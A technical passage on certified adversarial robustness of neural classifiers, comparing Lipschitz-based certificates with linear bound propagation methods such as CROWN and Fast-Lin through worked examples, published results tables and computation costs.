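The two ImageNet networks have the same size and design, but the clean accuracy of the one trained for radius 1 is 16 percentage points lower. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain the trade-off by considering an extremely large training radius. No useful classifier could meet it, so the best solution would be a constant function, which is perfectly robust but ignores the image. A moderate radius gives a network between a constant function and an unconstrained network.

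Certified images with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, so a network trained for a large ε must lose certificates or correct answers on images that resemble another class. *LiST* (2026) describes the difficulty as having to increase the margins and lower the Lipschitz constant at the same time.

The loss function determines which images receive large margins. Dividing the scores by a larger number, called the temperature, before computing the loss raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. BRONet's loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

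Which network is best therefore depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small training set.

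More training data can improve both clean and certified accuracy. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-weight network raised its clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6. The trade-off between the two on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to a shortage of training data. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each added image helps less as the set grows.

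Object detectors involve a similar trade-off. *LipSSD* (2026) applies Lipschitz constraints to a network that locates objects in images. The constrained network was competitive with the standard version on the KITTI and LARD datasets, but performed worse on unperturbed images from Pascal VOC. It took about twice as long to train, but no longer to run.

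## Lipschitz certificates compared with linear bound propagation

Lipschitz bounds and linear bound propagation both give valid certificates, but the certified radii for the same network and input can be far apart.

### One claim, four certificates

The ramp network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), outputs 1 at x = 3. Suppose the task is to certify that its output stays above 0. Moving left from x = 3, the output first reaches 0 at x = 0, so the true safe distance is 3. Four methods certify these radii:

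| Method | What it proves | Calculation | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | slope at most √2 · √2 = 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| LipSDP | slope at most 1 | 1/1 | 1 |
| Exact local constant | slope 0 up to distance 2, at most 1 beyond | best ball has R = 2 | 2 |
| Linear bound propagation | output at least 3 − ε for ε between 2 and 3 | 3 − ε > 0 | 3 |

In the last row, x ranges from 3 − ε to 3 + ε. The first neuron's input is positive for every ε below 3, so it outputs x. The second neuron receives values from 2 − ε to 2 + ε. If ε is at most 2, these values are never negative, so this neuron outputs x − 1 and the network's output is exactly x − (x − 1) = 1.

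For ε between 2 and 3, the second neuron is unstable. Its output weight is −1, so the lower bound on the network uses the neuron's upper line:

f(x) ≥ x − (2 + ε)(x − 3 + ε)/(2ε).

The coefficient of x on the right is (ε − 2)/(2ε), which is positive, so the bound is smallest at the left end, x = 3 − ε. The second term is zero there, so the minimum is 3 − ε.

A Lipschitz certificate divides the lead by a single slope, as if the output fell at the worst rate over the whole distance. But the ramp's output stays flat for the first two units and falls only over the third. RecurJac's refinement adds up local bounds over growing balls, so it accounts for the flat stretch and also certifies a radius of 3.

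The product bound and LipSDP lose accuracy for other reasons. The product bound ignores the opposite signs of the two output weights. LipSDP uses the signs but not the biases, so it gives the same bound on the flat part as on the slope. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves that biases can matter much more in wider networks, since for some networks with d hidden neurons, changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to d.

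Interval arithmetic also bounds the output directly, but it doesn't avoid these losses, because it combines the smallest value of ReLU(x) with the largest value of ReLU(x − 1), although both depend on the same x. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2ε, which certifies a radius of only 0.5, the same as the product bound. Linear bound propagation subtracts the coefficients of x before finding the worst input.

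### Larger regions make linear bounds looser

Linear bounds become less accurate as more neurons become unstable. Consider a staircase made of ten ramps:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) + … + ReLU(x − 18) − ReLU(x − 19).

The output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, again between x = 2 and x = 3, and so on until it reaches 10 at x = 19. No two ramps overlap, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 1. At x = 20, this constant certifies a radius of 10, while the true distance to an output of 0 is 20.

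CROWN certifies a radius of only 6.33. Once the region extends below x = 18, the neuron ReLU(x − 18) is unstable, and CROWN's rule replaces it with the line x − 18. This line is negative for x below 18, where the neuron outputs 0. At ε = 6, two such lines reduce the lower bound to 1, although the network's true minimum over the region is 7. Choosing the best slopes, as α-CROWN tries to do, raises the certified radius to 8.

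The Lipschitz certificate gives a larger radius here only because it uses the exact constant. A bound that ignores the biases must cover the case where all ten rising neurons are active and the other ten are inactive, so its slope is 10 and its radius is 1.

Splitting the interval into smaller pieces would tighten the linear bounds on the staircase, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes bound propagation as uninformative on large domains.

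### Why ℓ2 balls favour Lipschitz bounds

The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking. Take a network with n inputs that outputs

c − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/√n,

where c is positive and each |xᵢ| is ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). The task is to certify that the output stays above 0 near the origin. Away from the kinks, every entry of the gradient is 1/√n or −1/√n, so the gradient has length 1. The ℓ2 constant is therefore 1, which certifies the true safe distance, c. LipSDP finds this constant exactly, and the product bound gives 2, which certifies c/2.

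In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the origin, each input ranges from −ε to ε. The linear upper bounds on ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) are ½(xᵢ + ε) and ½(−xᵢ + ε), which add up to ε. The lower bound on the output is therefore c − √n·ε, and the certified radius is c/√n. For 784 inputs, this is 1/28 of LipSDP's radius and 1/14 of the product bound's.

The loss arises because linear bound propagation bounds each neuron separately. In an ℓ2 ball, any single input can reach ε, but they cannot all reach it at once. In an ℓ∞ ball they can, and the true safe distance is c/√n.

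### Published comparisons on the same networks

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compares Fast-Lip with Fast-Lin, an earlier form of CROWN that uses parallel upper and lower lines for each unstable neuron. The comparison is well controlled because Fast-Lip takes its neuron ranges from Fast-Lin, so both methods start with the same information about which ReLUs are active, inactive or unstable.

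The table shows average certified radii over 100 test images. Each radius is certified against one randomly chosen rival class. The last column gives the average distance at which an attack succeeded, which is an upper limit on the average radius any valid method can certify. The MNIST networks and the CIFAR-10 network have 1,024 neurons per hidden layer.

| Network | Norm | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
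|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.88 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 17.3 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.0018 | 0.728 | 1.58 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 0.022 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.059 | 0.973 |
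| | ℓ1 | 0.00000 | 0.092 | 0.865 | 22.2 |

Fast-Lip falls further behind Fast-Lin in the deeper networks. In ℓ∞, its radius is 81% of Fast-Lin's with two layers, 32% with four and 6% with seven. At each layer, Fast-Lip multiplies the ranges for the Jacobian's entries by additional uncertain gates, so the ranges widen quickly.

Fast-Lip does best in ℓ1 on the two-layer network, where its radius is 31% larger than Fast-Lin's and also exceeds the radius of 4.47 that the paper obtained with linear programs. The ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of a score difference is the largest entry of its gradient, so bounding each entry separately doesn't loosen the maximum. For ℓ∞ the entries are added, and the sum of their separate maxima can be too large because those maxima may require the same gates to be in different states.

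The product bound is competitive in ℓ2 on the four-layer MNIST network. Its average certified radius is 94% of Fast-Lin's and almost three times Fast-Lip's, even though it does not analyze individual images. On the three-layer network, however, it certifies only 0.102, compared with 0.439 for Fast-Lin, so the four-layer result does not generalize.

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the same networks, images and rival classes. On the four-layer MNIST network, CROWN raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.189 to 0.228 and the ℓ∞ radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, its radii were 26% larger than Fast-Lin's in all three norms. They were 12 to 21 times larger than Fast-Lip's, for a similar amount of computation.

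RecurJac is a stronger Lipschitz method than Fast-Lip, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare its certificates with CROWN's. The two papers that tested Fast-Lip allow an indirect comparison. For adversarially trained MNIST networks and the runner-up class, their Fast-Lip results agree to within 3%, so the networks may be the same. The average ℓ∞ radii are:

| Adversarially trained network | RecurJac | Fast-Lin |
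|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.116 | 0.147 |
| 4 layers | 0.074 | 0.096 |

If the networks and images match, Fast-Lin certifies about 30% more than RecurJac, and CROWN might certify even more. A similar comparison would be unreliable for ordinarily trained networks, because the papers' Fast-Lip results for them differ by a factor of almost two or more.

### How far both methods are from the true distance

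For networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, an exact verifier called Reluplex can find the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compared average ℓ∞ radii on two such MNIST networks:

| Layers | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 |
| 3 | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 |

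The better method certifies only 40% of the true distance with two layers and 34% with three. The linear programs find the best result that linear constraints on each ReLU allow, but they certify only slightly more. Most of the gap therefore comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear constraints, not from Fast-Lin's particular choice of lines.

The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest ℓ1 change that flips a ReLU network's decision to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every network, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

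The proof encodes set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a collection. In a simplified version, each input is 0 or 1, and changing it to 1 selects a set. The output becomes positive only when the selected sets contain every element, so the size of the smallest input change that makes the output positive equals the smallest number of sets needed.

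### Cost per input

A global Lipschitz bound is computed only once per network. Brau and colleagues say the resulting certificate takes less computation than any other currently known, because it needs only the scores from one forward pass. The certificate also gives a radius directly, while linear bound propagation tests one radius at a time and must search for the largest it can certify.

On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, CROWN took an average of 71.5 seconds per image on one processor core to compute an ℓ2 bound against only one rival class. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would take more than eight days. Graphics processors make the calculation much faster, but CROWN still has to repeat it for each new image.

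The difference matters most when a system needs a certificate for every prediction. A global bound already covers inputs the system has not yet received. Brau and colleagues say that even relaxed verifiers are not yet fast enough for soft real-time use, where a system must respond quickly but can tolerate an occasional delay.

The one-time computation can take a long time. Tobler's certifier needed 19 hours to bound a CIFAR-10 network, and CROWN, at 71.5 seconds per image, would process about 950 images in that time. The networks and hardware differ, so this is only a rough indication of how many images must be checked before the one-time computation saves time overall.

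In VNN-COMP, the competition whose recent top tools rely on α-CROWN, each problem specifies a network, an input region and a property, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. This format favors methods that can use extra time to examine one region more closely, for example by branch and bound. A fixed global Lipschitz bound doesn't improve with more time, and it cannot produce a counterexample.

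### Networks trained for each kind of certificate

Training can change the size of a certificate more than the choice between the two methods does. On a four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius for the runner-up class was 0.0072 with ordinary training and 0.096 with adversarial training. Fast-Lip's radius rose from 0.0009 to 0.041, so Fast-Lin's advantage shrank from a factor of 8 to 2.3.

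Training can also suit a network to a particular verifier. Interval-based training uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst scores within a ball around each training image, then adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. Interval arithmetic is loose on ordinary networks, as the ramp shows, but this training penalizes weights that make the intervals wide.

In 2024, De Palma and co-authors reported some of the strongest results of this kind. They combined interval bounds with adversarial examples during training and certified the finished networks with branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was about 63% and clean accuracy about 80%. At 8/255, they were about 35% and 54%.

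Lipschitz methods can do well in ℓ∞ if the architecture suits that norm. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2022, builds neurons from sorted absolute values and keeps each neuron's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 57% at radius 2/255, lower than that of the interval-trained networks, and about 40% at 8/255, higher than theirs.

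These percentages are not directly comparable with LipNeXt's ℓ2 results because the radii are measured in different norms. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy, 81.7%, is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The certified accuracy of 35% is for a box of ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Around a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of that box are at an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than 12 times LipNeXt's radius.

The ℓ2 radius of 108/255 allows a closer comparison because it converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. LipNeXt's largest CIFAR-10 network certified 55.8% of images at that radius, compared with about 63% at 2/255 for interval-based training. LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but also trained on generated images, so the comparison does not isolate the certification method's effect.

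Average radii need similar care because they depend on the rival class. On one ordinarily trained MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius was 0.018 against the runner-up class and 0.024 against the least likely class.

### Methods that use both kinds of bound

RecurJac already combines the two approaches, since it takes its neuron ranges from CROWN. Shi's method also applies linear bound propagation to the Jacobian.

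Shi and colleagues tested how this combination copes with wider networks. The table compares local ℓ∞ bounds for the synthetic-data network described earlier, which has 64 neurons per hidden layer, with those for a network twice as wide:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| 128 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 28.7 |

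For the wider network, RecurJac improves on the product bound by only 4%, compared with 28% for the linear relaxation and 42% for branch and bound. All three methods bound the slope, so a certificate that uses one of them still applies the worst-case slope to the whole distance. Shi and colleagues did not compare the resulting certified radii with those from bounding the output directly.

Lipschitz bounds can also supply the neuron ranges, as they do in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. A verifier could compute a second range for each neuron by linear bound propagation and keep only the values in both. The smaller range would still be valid, because the neuron's true value lies in both ranges. Combining them could help most in ℓ2, where linear bounds may treat many neurons as reaching their extremes together.

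A program can also use the two kinds of certificate in sequence, applying a global Lipschitz bound to every input and then linear bound propagation only where the first certificate is too small. Branch and bound can handle the inputs that remain. On the four-layer MNIST network in ℓ2, where the product bound's average radius was close to Fast-Lin's, the first step might certify many inputs with almost no computation. In ℓ∞ the product bound's average radius was only 0.00001, so nearly every input would need the slower methods.
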